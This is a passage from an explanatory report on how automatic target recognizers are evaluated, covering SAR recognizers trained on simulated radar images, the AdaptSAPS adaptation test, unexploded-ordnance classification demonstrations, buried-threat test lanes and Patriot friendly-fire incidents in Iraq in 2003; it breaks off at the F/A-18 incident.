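MSTAR's recognizer predicted signatures while it was running, but neural networks need thousands of labeled examples beforehand, so their developers use simulators to produce whole training sets. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) describes one such simulator, Salsa. An engineer starts with a three-dimensional model whose surface is made of small flat facets, assigns each facet a material with a known reflectivity and places the model on simulated ground. Salsa sends a dense grid of rays toward the model and follows each one as it bounces from surface to surface. At the last facet each ray hits, Salsa calculates the strength and phase of the returning wave. It then adds up all the returns, which reinforce or cancel one another as real echoes do.

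A real radar sends hundreds or thousands of pulses along its flight path and combines them into one image. Simulating every pulse is slow, so Salsa has a fast mode that calculates the echoes once, from the middle of the path, and places them on a grid. It then blurs the result to match the real radar's resolution and adds noise. The fast mode leaves out anything that changes during the flight, such as part of the vehicle gradually falling into shadow.

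Salsa makes 21,600 images in seven minutes on one graphics card. In 2022, the same French company, Scalian, needed two weeks and two personal computers to make that many with an older simulator called MOCEM.

### What the pairs in SAMPLE measure

The public part of SAMPLE has 1,345 pairs of images, covering ten vehicle types. Each pair has a measured and a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* explains that, to match the images, the dataset's makers corrected errors in vehicle models left over from the MSTAR program and adjusted the hatches, doors and equipment to agree with photographs from the original flights. The radar's wavelength was about 3 cm, so they had to check details of about that size. They also copied the radar's settings, but not the ground, which in the simulation was flat, slightly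 rough and empty.

This matching separates two kinds of error. A recognizer trained on ordinary simulated images may fail on a real tank because the tank model had the wrong equipment, or because the simulator got the physics or the ground wrong. SAMPLE largely removes the first cause. A tester can train one network on measured images and another on simulated ones, test both on measured images, and attribute most of the difference in performance to the simulator. Some mismatch remains because nobody modeled the dents and dirt on the real vehicles.

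SAMPLE's makers found that a network trained on measured images was almost perfect, while one trained only on simulated images suffered a "dramatic performance hit". In *Soft Segmented Randomization*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained eight networks on 806 simulated images at depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees, then tested them on 539 measured images at 17 degrees. Without any remedy, the networks scored between 36% and 79%.

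### Randomizing the background

The simplest remedies make the simulated and measured images look more alike. Scarnati and Lewis (2019), in *A deep learning approach to the Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment*, smoothed out speckle, reduced the number of brightness levels and transferred clutter between images, which helped when they had no measured images to train on. Kreucher, in *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, tried six ways of preparing the images with more than thirty networks. The methods normally used for photographs did poorly because a few very bright points on a vehicle dominated the image.

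Other remedies vary the simulated images so much that the network cannot rely on their peculiarities. Kreucher shifted vehicles off center, blurred them slightly and swapped some bright pixels with their neighbors, to imitate small differences between the vehicle model and the real vehicle. Kim and colleagues mainly varied the ground. Their software fits three bell curves to the brightness values in each image. The two darker curves mostly represent ground and shadow, and the brightest mostly represents the vehicle. It randomly changes the average and spread of the two darker curves, leaves the brightest unchanged and adds noise.

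The full method raised the accuracy of ResNet18, a widely used image-recognition network, from 52% to 95%. Noise alone raised it to 62%, and noise with a simple random contrast change raised it to 90%, so most of the gain did not depend on the bell curves. All eight networks scored between 88% and 95% with the full method.

Kim and colleagues also cut the vehicles and their shadows out of the measured images and pasted them onto other ground from the MSTAR clutter scenes. ResNet18 scored 93% with the full method and 80% without it. This is a useful but incomplete test of changed surroundings, because the pasted vehicles still carried reflections from the ground where they had stood.

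### Vehicles that do not match the model

Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, argued that SAMPLE was unrealistically easy because an army simulating an enemy's tank will rarely have photographs of that particular tank's open hatches. They also noticed that SAMPLE's makers had shifted each measured image to line up with its simulated counterpart, which requires knowing which vehicle is in the image before the recognizer has identified it.

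To measure how much this mattered, they returned to the unshifted images and added T-72s and BMP-2s other than those SAMPLE's models matched. They then tested ten training methods that another team had tried on SAMPLE, and the best score fell from 91% to 49%. Shifting the training images at random raised it to 66%, so poor alignment explains part of the loss. The experiment does not show how much of the rest came from the new vehicles.

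The team also built its own training set from vehicle models it found on the internet, one for each of the ten types in the standard MSTAR test. These models had many faults. The truck was 40 cm too long and lacked its rear bumper and winch, the bulldozer's blade was in the wrong position, and a log on the back of an antiaircraft vehicle was as reflective as metal. The measured test images showed the vehicles from all sides. The table shows how accuracy rose as the team added one technique after another.

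| Training method, each row adding to the one above | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| ResNet18 alone | 19–24% |
| Random shifts of the image | 26–43% |
| Random background, noise, resolution and missing bright points | 50% |
| Adversarial training | 67% |
| A larger network | 73% |
| Averaging over ten networks | 74% |
| Averaging over shifted copies of each test image | 75% |

The ranges in the first two rows depend on how bright the team assumed the ground would be. Randomization added 7 percentage points when the team assumed the level closest to the real MSTAR ground, and 25 when it assumed the worst of the levels it tried. Developers seldom know this brightness in advance, so the larger gain may be closer to what happens in practice. Adversarial training, which added 16 points, makes the small changes to each image that would most mislead the network, then trains the network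 on the altered image. The size of each gain also depends on the order in which the team added the techniques.

The benefit of more accurate vehicle models was less clear. The team compared its own images, made from faulty vehicle models, with SAMPLE's on the five vehicle types they shared, using the same number of training images and a plain ResNet18. Without random shifts, accuracy was 43% with the team's images and 36% with SAMPLE's. With shifts, it was 37% with the team's and 50% with SAMPLE's. The two sets came from different simulators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vehicle models, but it does suggest that matching one particular vehicle closely is of limited use for recognizing others of its type. Adding more viewing angles had a larger effect. With the team's full training method, increasing the number of simulated images from 386 to 2,215 raised accuracy from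 64% to 79%.

Recognizers trained on measured images also lose accuracy on unfamiliar vehicles. When Camus and colleagues trained an older network on measured images of one T-72 and tested it on other T-72s, its accuracy on that type averaged 72%, compared with 93% on the tank it had trained on. Their own recognizer, trained only on simulated images, scored 77% on T-72s. But it also used a newer network and adversarial training, so the comparison does not show that simulated images are better than measured ones.

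### Changing the simulator

*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compares two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa, using the same vehicle models, materials and training method. MOCEM looks for a limited list of shapes that reflect radar strongly, such as flat plates and corners, and applies a formula to each. Salsa traces rays and needs no such list. Although the two simulators use much of the same physics, recognizers trained on MOCEM's images scored 80.6% on the measured MSTAR images, while those trained on Salsa's scored 86.4%. Training on both raised the score to 87.9%.

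Even the combined recognizer labeled about a fifth of the T-72 images as the T-62, an older tank of similar size. If "main battle tank" counts as a correct answer for both types, the recognizer was right on 92% of the tank images.

The 2026 experiments varied the simulated ground under the vehicle. When the simulation left out waves bouncing between the vehicle and the ground, accuracy was 77.9%. Perfectly flat ground raised it to 79.4%, and nine kinds of rough ground gave between 82.3% and 86.4%. A developer would not know which kind to choose for a new location, so Camus and colleagues mixed all nine. Single networks trained on the mixture averaged 86.5%, matching the best single kind of ground. Averaging the answers of five networks gave 87%.

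That is still well below the 99% that networks reach when trained on measured MSTAR images, but the lower figure may be more meaningful. A network trained on simulated images with random backgrounds cannot have memorized the patches of ground that the measured training and test images share.

### Whether the measured images stayed out of it

None of the networks in the simulated-to-measured tests described so far learned directly from measured images, but the researchers' own knowledge of such images influenced their choices. Kim and colleagues designed their method after comparing the brightness of measured and simulated images, and they picked the amount of noise after trying five levels. If they judged those levels by accuracy on the test images, the final score is somewhat too high. Picking the best of five settings could not explain a rise from 52% to 95%, but it could account for some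 of the 4-point advantage over the simpler contrast change.

The French team judged ray spacing by accuracy on the MSTAR test images. This probably made little difference, because accuracy barely changed between one ray per square millimeter and one per square centimeter, and fell to 42% only when the rays were about 30 cm apart. A greater concern is that the team has used the same 3,203 test images since 2022, while its score rose from 75% to 87%, and some of its design choices may suit those images in particular.

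A blind test would answer this objection. In 2025, Camus and colleagues reported one that used different vehicles and a different radar. The people who made the simulated images and trained the networks had never seen the test images. Camus and colleagues said the results were similar but gave no figures.

Many developers will have a few measured images and want to train on them. In *Improving SAR ATR Using Synthetic Data via Transfer Learning*, Raeker, Hill and colleagues trained a network on SAMPLE's simulated images and then on about 45 measured ones. On five vehicle types, the network was 64.4% accurate when trained on simulated images alone, 77.2% on the measured images alone, and 90.6% on both. In related experiments, training on simulated images first at least halved the number of measured images needed for a given accuracy. The team kept only the 500 brightest pixels of each image,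 which removes most of the ground. But the measured training images still showed the same individual vehicles as the test images, so the gain might be smaller for a tank that nobody had imaged before.

### Evidence for a simulator

There can be no more reason to trust a recognizer trained on simulated images than to trust the simulator. If testers cannot obtain a vehicle to image, they have to argue that the simulator is accurate for that vehicle before relying on the recognizer to identify it. The usual evidence is that the simulator was accurate for other vehicles, for which measured images exist. The argument is stronger if those vehicles are similar in shape and material to the missing one, and if the developers did not adjust the simulator to fit them.

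Testing on more simulated images does not fill this gap. In 2026, the French team tested its recognizers on simulated copies of the MSTAR test images, set on nine kinds of ground and altered to make them harder. The recognizers averaged 93.6% accuracy, compared with about 87% on the real images, so the simulated test showed only about half the true error rate. In the simulated test, recognizers trained on a single kind of ground lost almost 4 points on the others, while those trained on all nine did not. The measured MSTAR images include too few kinds of ground to check whether this holds on real ground.

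A failure may not appear in training. In the 2022 experiments, every training method seemed to have worked, and only tests on measured images revealed that some scored about 20%. Camus and colleagues concluded that real images of a target are more useful for adjusting and validating a simulation than for training. However, Raeker's results show that training on a few dozen measured images can raise accuracy by 26 points. Developers can't use the same images for training or adjustment and then for an independent test.

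Another gap in SAMPLE was that every test image showed one of the ten vehicle types. Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio later added the rest of the public MSTAR images in *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, so researchers could test a recognizer on new variants of its targets and on vehicles it had not been trained on.

### A recognizer that starts with one tank

AdaptSAPS grew out of a conference discussion in April 2003, at which DARPA's Steve Welby argued for systems that adapt to new circumstances. The Air Force released it that August as a set of programs for the public MSTAR data. A researcher supplies a recognizer, and the programs feed it images, score its output and give it the right answers.

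Wise and colleagues deliberately give the recognizer a poor start, which leaves it plenty of room to improve. Before its first mission, it gets only 72 images of a single T-72 at one depression angle and 72 images of the easiest clutter, such as open grass and forest canopy. It then goes through ten missions of 120 images each.

| Mission | Targets | Confusers | Clutter | Share of targets, confusers and clutter |
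|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Benign | Standard T-72s | None | Grass, forest canopy | 40/0/60 |
| 2. Baseline | Varied T-72s | Slicy | Edges, corners, large buildings | 40/10/50 |
| 3. Target-rich | Varied T-72s | Slicy | As in 2 | 60/10/30 |
| 4. Target-poor | Varied T-72s | Slicy | As in 2 | 30/10/60 |
| 5. Hard clutter | Varied T-72s | Slicy | Small buildings, vehicles | 40/10/50 |
| 6. Confusers | Varied T-72s | Slicy, truck, bulldozer | As in 2 | 40/30/30 |
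| 7. Tracked targets | Tracked types | Slicy | As in 2 | 40/10/50 |
| 8. Wheeled targets | Combat types | Slicy | As in 2 | 40/10/50 |
| 9. Moderate | Tracked types | Slicy, truck | Trees, rocks | 40/20/40 |
| 10. Hard | Combat types | Slicy, truck, bulldozer | As in 5 | 40/30/30 |

The recognizer sees one image at a time and outputs "target" or "no target", along with the probability that a target is present. The program then gives the correct answer, and the recognizer can adjust itself before the next image. It is told when a new mission begins but not what has changed.

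Some missions require the recognizer to learn new objects. Between missions 3 and 4, however, the kinds of object stay the same and the share of targets drops from 60% to 30%. If the evidence in an image favors a target by 2 to 1, the correct probability that the object is a target is 75% in mission 3 but 46% in mission 4. Even a recognizer that has learned every vehicle perfectly therefore has to detect that targets have become rarer.

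The missions vary the targets less than a real deployment might. All the images come from depression angles between 15 and 17 degrees. No vehicle has its turret turned, because the public data have no images of turned turrets at those angles.

### Scoring adaptation

The AdaptSAPS score combines two measures:

(E + (1 − D)) / 2

E is the error in the reported probabilities. It is calculated by ranking the images by probability, dividing them into five equal groups, and averaging the gap between each group's average probability and its actual share of targets. D is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen target gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-target. If E is 0.10 and D is 0.90, the score is (0.10 + (1 − 0.90)) / 2 = 0.10. Lower scores are better, and a perfect recognizer scores zero.

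Giving the two measures equal weight can produce odd results. In a long mission with 40% targets, a recognizer that outputs 40% every time cannot distinguish targets from other objects, but it has almost no error in its probabilities and a D of 0.5, for a score of about 0.25. A recognizer with a D of 0.90 and an E of 0.40 gets the same score, although it could be very useful once someone corrected its probabilities. Testers therefore need to see E and D separately. The score also leaves out the recognizer's "target" or "no target" answers, so it does not show whether the recognizer's threshold is sensible.

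Testers compare the four quarters of each mission to see whether a recognizer is learning. Each quarter has only 30 images, six in each of the five groups, so chance has a large effect. Even a recognizer that correctly reported 40% every time would have an E of about 0.2 in a quarter and about 0.1 over the whole mission. Wise and colleagues warned users to compare scores only between samples of similar size.

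The package included only a trivial example recognizer, so it gave researchers a way to measure adaptation but no evidence that adaptation worked. By January 2004, 41 people had downloaded it from the Air Force's website and 295 from another site. Many of those who answered a questionnaire were still experimenting and had no real conclusions.

### Learning from wrong answers

AdaptSAPS assumes that human analysts later examine every image and correctly label whether it contained a target. Wise and colleagues acknowledged that this was unrealistic and hoped to add mistakes in a later version. The recognizer also trains on these labels, so if analysts mistake a decoy for a target, as the software did, it will learn to report more decoys. Analysts may also check only the images that the recognizer flags. Their feedback would then correct its false alarms but not its missed targets, and it might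 flag fewer and fewer images.

Even with perfect feedback, adaptation makes a test less informative about the system in use, because a recognizer that adjusts itself after every image is a slightly different system each time. The 3/n rule for tests without a failure assumes that every trial tests the same system. If a fixed recognizer found all 48 targets in a mission, the rule would show that it misses fewer than about 6%. For a recognizer that changed 120 times during the mission, the result would cover a series of versions, only the last of which is used in the next mission.

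One way to ensure that the software in use is the software that was tested is to let the recognizer learn only between missions. Engineers can collect the feedback, check it, retrain the software and test the new version on withheld images before anyone uses it. This gives testers a fixed system to examine, but the recognizer keeps making the same mistakes until the next version is ready, and testers need new withheld images for each version. Project Maven, a later Pentagon program, also retrained its software after deployment.

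The withheld images should include old conditions as well as new ones, because a network that learns to recognize wheeled vehicles can become worse at recognizing tanks. The ten missions in AdaptSAPS never return to earlier conditions. A tester could check for this problem by running mission 1 again after mission 10, with new images, to see whether the recognizer still finds ordinary T-72s on open grass.

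## Buried mines and unexploded shells, where digging reveals the truth

The AdaptSAPS test assumed that someone would later supply the right answer for every image. On old firing ranges, people can do this by digging up each object and looking at it. Telling a buried unexploded shell from scrap metal is similar to recognizing vehicles, but the sensor passes directly over a stationary object, it records no ordinary picture, and the main decision is whether to dig. The two tasks still pose similar testing problems, because targets are rare, clutter is plentiful and somebody has to choose a threshold.

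In 2003, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that more than 10 million acres of the United States might contain unexploded munitions. The board also found that more than 99% of the objects cleanup crews dug up were harmless, and that digging them up could take 75% of a project's budget (Cazares, Tuley and Ayers, 2011, *The UXO Classification Demonstration at Former Camp Butner, NC*). According to the *Discrimination Report*, Congress put money for better methods into the 2006 defense budget. The money went to the Environmental Security Technology Certification Program (ESTCP), a Defense Department program that tests environmental technology in the field.

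### Ranked lists and sealed answers

The usual sensor uses a coil to send a magnetic pulse into the ground. The pulse starts electric currents in any buried metal, and a second coil picks up the field of those currents as they die away. The currents last longer in thick metal than in thin. Analysts fit a model that describes how strongly the object responds along three perpendicular axes. A shell is long and round, so it gives one strong response and two weaker, nearly equal ones, while a jagged fragment usually gives three different ones.

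The standard instrument, the EM61-MK2, has one transmitting coil and one receiving coil. Two newer instruments, MetalMapper and TEMTADS, have several of each and can stop over an object to measure it from many directions.

In each demonstration, a team surveyed the site and listed every signal above a threshold. At Camp Butner, a former Army training camp in North Carolina, ESTCP set the threshold at the weakest signal it expected from a 37-mm shell buried 30 cm deep at the least favorable angle. Analysts from several companies and universities received the list and the sensor data, and could learn what some of the objects were for training. They ranked the rest from most likely scrap to most likely munition and marked a cutoff between the likely scrap they would leave in the ground and the objects they would dig up. They included any object they couldn't analyze among those to dig up.

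Crews dug up all the objects, including those the analysts would have left in the ground. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, then scored each list against answers that the analysts had not seen. Because the analysts had already committed to a stopping point, the score covered that choice as well as their ranking.

Some labels required judgment even after digging. At Camp San Luis Obispo in California, crews found a few dozen broken rockets and mortar rounds that were not clearly either munitions or fragments. The project team had to decide which ones to count, and it included some that could not explode but might alarm the public.

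### Three sites of rising difficulty

Before 2007, researchers had tested these methods only on artificial sites, where testers buried munitions and scrap based on what they thought a firing range contained. ESTCP moved to real ranges and started with an easy one. Camp Sibert in Alabama had flat ground and only one type of munition, the large 4.2-inch mortar round, so size alone separated most munitions from scrap. San Luis Obispo had a hillside and at least four known types of munition. ESTCP chose Camp Butner because it had 37-mm shells, which are about as big as the fragments of larger shells. It also had more than 400 signals per acre, compared with 100 to 200 at San Luis Obispo.

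For each site, the table gives one result from the standard sensor and one from a newer sensor. The figures for the first two sites come from *Classification Approaches in Munitions Response, San Luis Obispo, California* (Nelson, Andrews and Kaye, 2010), and those for the third come from *Classification Approaches in Munitions Response, Camp Butner, North Carolina* (Andrews, Nelson and Kaye, 2011).

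| Site | Sensor and analysts | Munitions missed | Scrap correctly left in the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp Sibert, 2007 | EM61-MK2, Parsons | 1 of 118 | 44% of 428 |
| Camp Sibert, 2007 | Berkeley UXO Discriminator, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 0 of 56 | 97% of 209 |
| San Luis Obispo, 2009 | EM61-MK2, Sky Research | 0 | about 650 of 1,200 |
| San Luis Obispo, 2009 | MetalMapper, Geometrics | 3 | about 1,000 of 1,300 |
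| Camp Butner, 2010 | EM61-MK2, NAEVA | 6 | nearly 600 of 2,100 |
| Camp Butner, 2010 | TEMTADS, Dartmouth College | 0 | 96% of 2,219 |

Nelson and colleagues gave a lower figure for MetalMapper at San Luis Obispo in their conclusions, about 800 of more than 1,200. By either figure, the newer sensors let analysts leave far more scrap in the ground. The difference between the newer sensors and the standard one was greatest at Butner, where the standard sensor's two useful measurements, size and how fast the signal died away, were nearly the same for 37-mm shells and fragments. NAEVA's six misses were all 37-mm shells. Even with a perfect stopping point, NAEVA could have left only about 300 pieces of scrap in the ground.

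Dartmouth's result was the best at Butner. The team asked for the identities of 75 objects, then found every remaining munition while digging up 41 pieces of scrap. It could also tell 37-mm shells with a rotating band, the ring that makes a shell spin, from those that had lost it. But Dartmouth's list was one of 54, and many others did much worse with the same data. The two official accounts differ on who did well. Andrews and colleagues wrote that the developers of the methods generally outperformed the commercial firms, while Cazares and colleagues concluded that the commercial firms outperformed the organizations that mentored them.

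By 2017, the program had run 19 demonstrations with 538 scored lists, and some sites contained munitions as small as 20 mm. Cazares, Ayers and Tuley (2017), in *Live-Site UXO Classification Demonstrations*, concluded that by 2011 most organizations at most sites could identify every munition while rejecting more than 70% of the scrap. That conclusion is somewhat generous because, when a team missed a munition, the paper's chart showed the best result the team could have had if it had chosen its stopping point in hindsight, which a cleanup crew cannot do.

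### Why analysts missed munitions

At San Luis Obispo, crews dug up three unexpected types of munition. Analysts flagged the two large ones, a 3-inch mortar round and a 5-inch rocket warhead, on nearly all the lists. Geometrics and Signal Innovations Group, both working with MetalMapper data, rejected the third, a single 37-mm shell. Nelson and colleagues explained that it seemed too small to be a munition because the smallest type the analysts knew about was 60 mm across.

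Damaged munitions caused more of the errors. A 60-mm mortar round that had lost its tail gave a signal about 40% weaker than a complete one. Analysts working from the standard sensor's data never saw one of these broken rounds, because its signal measured 10.7 millivolts and ESTCP had set the detection threshold for complete rounds, at 11.3.

Nelson and colleagues argued that successful teams reliably found whatever posed an immediate threat and made their errors on partial rounds. Their own results do not entirely support this. NAEVA missed two 4.2-inch mortar rounds that the testers had planted, and an analysis of TEMTADS data missed a mostly intact 60-mm round.

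Objects lying close together also caused errors. At Butner, a MetalMapper measurement picked up both a 37-mm shell and a smaller piece of metal. A model that assumed one object gave a response nothing like a shell's, while a model that allowed for two recovered the shell's response. Sky Research had run both models but submitted the wrong result to its classifier, so the shell was ranked far down among the scrap. The opposite error occurred when two fragments lying parallel in one hole looked like a 105-mm shell.

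Some measurements were too weak. In many of these cases, the operators could have noticed and measured again before leaving the field.

### What planted munitions can show

Real ranges contain thousands of pieces of scrap but very few munitions, and the demonstration area at Camp Sibert had none. ESTCP therefore planted inert munitions, 200 at San Luis Obispo and 160 at Butner, and kept their positions secret from the analysts. Cazares and colleagues called this reliance on planted munitions the main limitation of the demonstrations.

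At Butner, the crews found only 11 munitions besides the planted shells, and four of those were empty. By the rule for tests without a failure, a perfect score on all 171 munitions would put the miss rate below about 2%, while a perfect score on the 11 alone would allow a miss rate of up to 24%. The 2% figure holds only if the planted shells were as hard to recognize as the others. They were probably easier, because the testers had placed them away from other strong signals. Andrews and colleagues called this an artificial constraint and said later demonstrations would drop it.

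The scrap results don't have this weakness. All the scrap was already on the site, so the share that analysts could leave in the ground was measured on real clutter, which is possible in few tests of vehicle recognizers.

### Test lanes for buried explosives

Soldiers looking for mines and homemade bombs under a road need results while they are moving. One method is ground-penetrating radar, which sends pulses into the soil from a row of antennas on the front of a vehicle. A prescreener passes suspicious spots to a slower program, as in Lincoln Laboratory's system.

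Testers build lanes for these systems by burying threats at recorded positions. In a blind lane, they withhold those positions until the developers submit their results.

*A Large-Scale Multi-Institutional Evaluation of Advanced Discrimination Algorithms for Buried Threat Detection* (Malof, Reichman and colleagues, 2018) shows how to divide the data, though its evaluation was not blind in this sense. It used 13 lanes at two US sites, one temperate and one dry. The lanes held 659 buried threats, and the vehicle passed over each about seven times on average, for a total of 4,552 encounters.

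If testers assigned those passes to training and test sets at random, most test passes would have a near-copy in the training set. With seven passes over an object and an even split, a test pass has a 98% chance of sharing its object with at least one training pass. *On Choosing Training and Testing Data for Supervised Algorithms* (2016) describes one precaution, putting all the alarms from the same small area into the same group. Malof and colleagues went further by training each program on 12 lanes, testing it on the thirteenth, and repeating this until every lane had served as the test.

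Splitting by lane keeps any buried object from appearing in both the training and test sets, but the training data still include other lanes from the same site. To estimate performance in a new region, a tester would have to train on the temperate site and test on the dry one, or the reverse. A lane split also doesn't stop developers from tuning their designs by hand. The five institutions in the study had the data from all 13 lanes and knew the scoring rules while they worked.

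Malof and colleagues also left the false alarm rates off their published curves to protect a proprietary system, so readers can see which program did better but not how often a false alarm, such as a stone, would stop the vehicle.

*A fully convolutional neural network to classify UXOs* (2026) tested a neural network on data from a 2021 "blind grid" with 17 munitions and 18 pieces of scrap. The objects' identities were already known by the time of this test. With help from a safety rule that corrected one mistake, the network labeled all the munitions correctly, but it also labeled five pieces of scrap as munitions. Even if the test had been fully blind, 17 successes would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 16%.

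### From demonstrations to real cleanups

ESTCP invited state and federal regulators to help choose the sites, design the tests and review the results. Their involvement mattered because they would have to agree to leave metal in the ground. Later, while demonstrations were still going on, Andrews and Nelson issued interim guidance in which they called classification ready for some ordinary cleanup projects.

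The Army Corps of Engineers was an early user, at Camp Edwards in Massachusetts. In the demonstration there, analysts correctly classified over 90% of the munitions and up to 75% of the scrap, according to SERDP-ESTCP, the joint office of the program and its research counterpart. Classifying over 90% of munitions correctly is a looser standard than finding every one. With the regulators' agreement, the Corps adopted MetalMapper for the rest of the work and expected to cut costs by 55%. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Addendum Quality Assurance Project Plan, Former Fort Ord, California* (2023) covers the method's later use at another old base.

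Classification saves money by letting crews leave harmless objects in the ground. ITRC's *Geophysical Classification for Munitions Response* (2014), a fact sheet from a coalition of public agencies and companies, estimated that classification would have cut the number of harmless objects dug up at Camp Beale in California from 1,310 to 285. Andrews and colleagues calculated that leaving 90% of the scrap in the ground would allow 2.4 times as much land to be cleared on a fixed budget.

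Leaving those spots undug also means there is no ground truth for them. In a real cleanup, crews dig only on one side of the stopping point, so they discover their false alarms but hardly any of their misses. The scorers at Butner found that analysts improved when they could revise their lists after the first digs, but that feedback also reveals hardly any misses.

Crews can dig up a sample of the objects classified as scrap, and ITRC (2013) described such checks as required. But a sample is weak evidence when munitions are rare. Suppose analysts classify 2,000 objects as scrap, and a crew digs up 300 of them at random and finds no munitions. At 95% confidence, as many as 18 of the 2,000 could still be munitions.

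Planting munitions is a more direct way to measure the miss rate. If the project managers hide 100 inert shells on the site and the analysts, who don't know where they are, mark all of them for digging, the miss rate is probably below 3%. At that rate, if the site has 20 real munitions, the analysts should miss fewer than one on average. This calculation works only if the planted shells resemble the real ones in type, depth, damage and surroundings.

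Andrews and colleagues therefore considered planted objects critical in real cleanups. They suggested that managers could plant types of object the analysts don't expect, but advised against burying anything smaller or deeper than the cleanup was meant to find, because nobody would learn anything from a failure to find it. Planted objects also test the survey itself. At Butner, the MetalMapper survey missed two planted 37-mm shells that it should have found easily. In a real cleanup, the crew would have had to stop until someone explained the failure.

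At San Luis Obispo, each team also checked its sensor every morning and evening by running it over a short strip of known objects and comparing the readings with the expected ones. Andrews and colleagues recommended that the project team reconsider its assumptions after the first round of digging. If a crew finds an unexpected type of shell, analysts can lower the threshold and rank everything again using the stored data.

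### What could carry over to targeting

Much of this depends on conditions that are rare in war. A shell that has been buried for decades stays in place between measurements, and nobody disguises it or changes its shape in response to the last survey. The crew can spend weeks analyzing the data and then dig up the object to check their conclusions. After an air strike, by contrast, the wreck may lie in enemy territory, and there is usually no reason to examine the vehicles that the recognizer passed over.

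Several parts of the method don't need those conditions. An armed force can have an outside body score a recognizer against sealed answers, and can require its developers to fix the threshold first. It can divide its images by location, and start at an easy site before moving to harder ones, so that a failure points to whatever changed. It can keep the data and the reasons for each decision, so that analysts can reconsider old results after a surprise.

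Planting objects could also help test target recognition. An armed force could park its own military vehicles alongside buses and tractors in an area where its drones are searching and nobody can fire. It could also slip recorded images with known answers into the stream that analysts review. Either check would measure how often the recognizer and the people using it mistake a bus for a missile launcher during ordinary work. These checks cover only the objects that someone thought to plant, and an enemy has good reason to use others.

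The way cleanup crews handle doubtful cases would be harder to copy. They dig up any object they are unsure about, which Nelson and colleagues priced at $90 to $150 a hole. With a doubtful vehicle, the cautious choice is to hold fire, but people can die if the vehicle turns out to be a missile launcher.

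## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

Crews of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defense system, faced a similar choice in Iraq in 2003 and had a minute or less to make it. In the first two weeks of the invasion, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar.

Patriot's radar follows an object as a track, a series of measured positions, and the software classifies the track by speed, altitude and flight path rather than from an image. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* lists the main classes as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Patriot is therefore an automated target classifier, and one of the few whose mistakes in combat led to public inquiries.

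The software also uses identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft should reply. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used several kinds of code, including the encrypted Mode 4 and the simpler, unencrypted Mode 1.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

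The rules for firing also depended on how the software classified a target, so a friendly aircraft lost most of its protection once the software labeled it a missile. A battery commander told FlightGlobal that crews could not fire on an unknown aircraft in a flight corridor, even if its IFF had failed. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) reported that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles.

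### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. Kuwait time on March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

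A British Board of Inquiry investigated, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes its findings. The Patriot crew had followed their rules for self-defense. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broader criteria make Patriot less likely to overlook an attacking missile, but more friendly aircraft will also meet them.

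The Tornado's transponder had a fault. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. Mode 4 had worked when ground staff checked it before the engines started. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The crew could have followed the procedures for aircraft without IFF only if they had known about the fault.

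The Patriot battery had equipment problems too. Nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without a working transponder.

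The Board listed eight contributory factors, including flight routes that did not account for the Patriot batteries' locations. The US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and found no negligence. The accident would not have happened without that failure, but the failure put the aircraft in danger only because its ordinary descent also looked like an attack.

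### The F-16 and the F/A-18

There is little public evidence about the second incident, on March 24. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that a Patriot crew had left their battery on automatic while they took cover, and that the radar misidentified a US F-16 as an enemy. According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), the crew were sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire. The F-16's pilot was looking for Iraqi air defenses when he noticed that a ground radar was tracking him, and he damaged it with an anti-radiation missile. With nobody at the screens, the crew could not have corrected the system, however much time they had. The Defense Science Board's summary says only that the aircraft fired on a battery believed to be an enemy system, without describing how Patriot had classified the F-16.

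After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

Just after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 near Karbala after a bombing raid. UPI (2003) reported that he had named Patriot batteries as one of his main worries in his last email home. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reconstructed what happened from unnamed Army sources. Riggs, a television reporter, had spent part of the war with the battery that fired but had left before that night.

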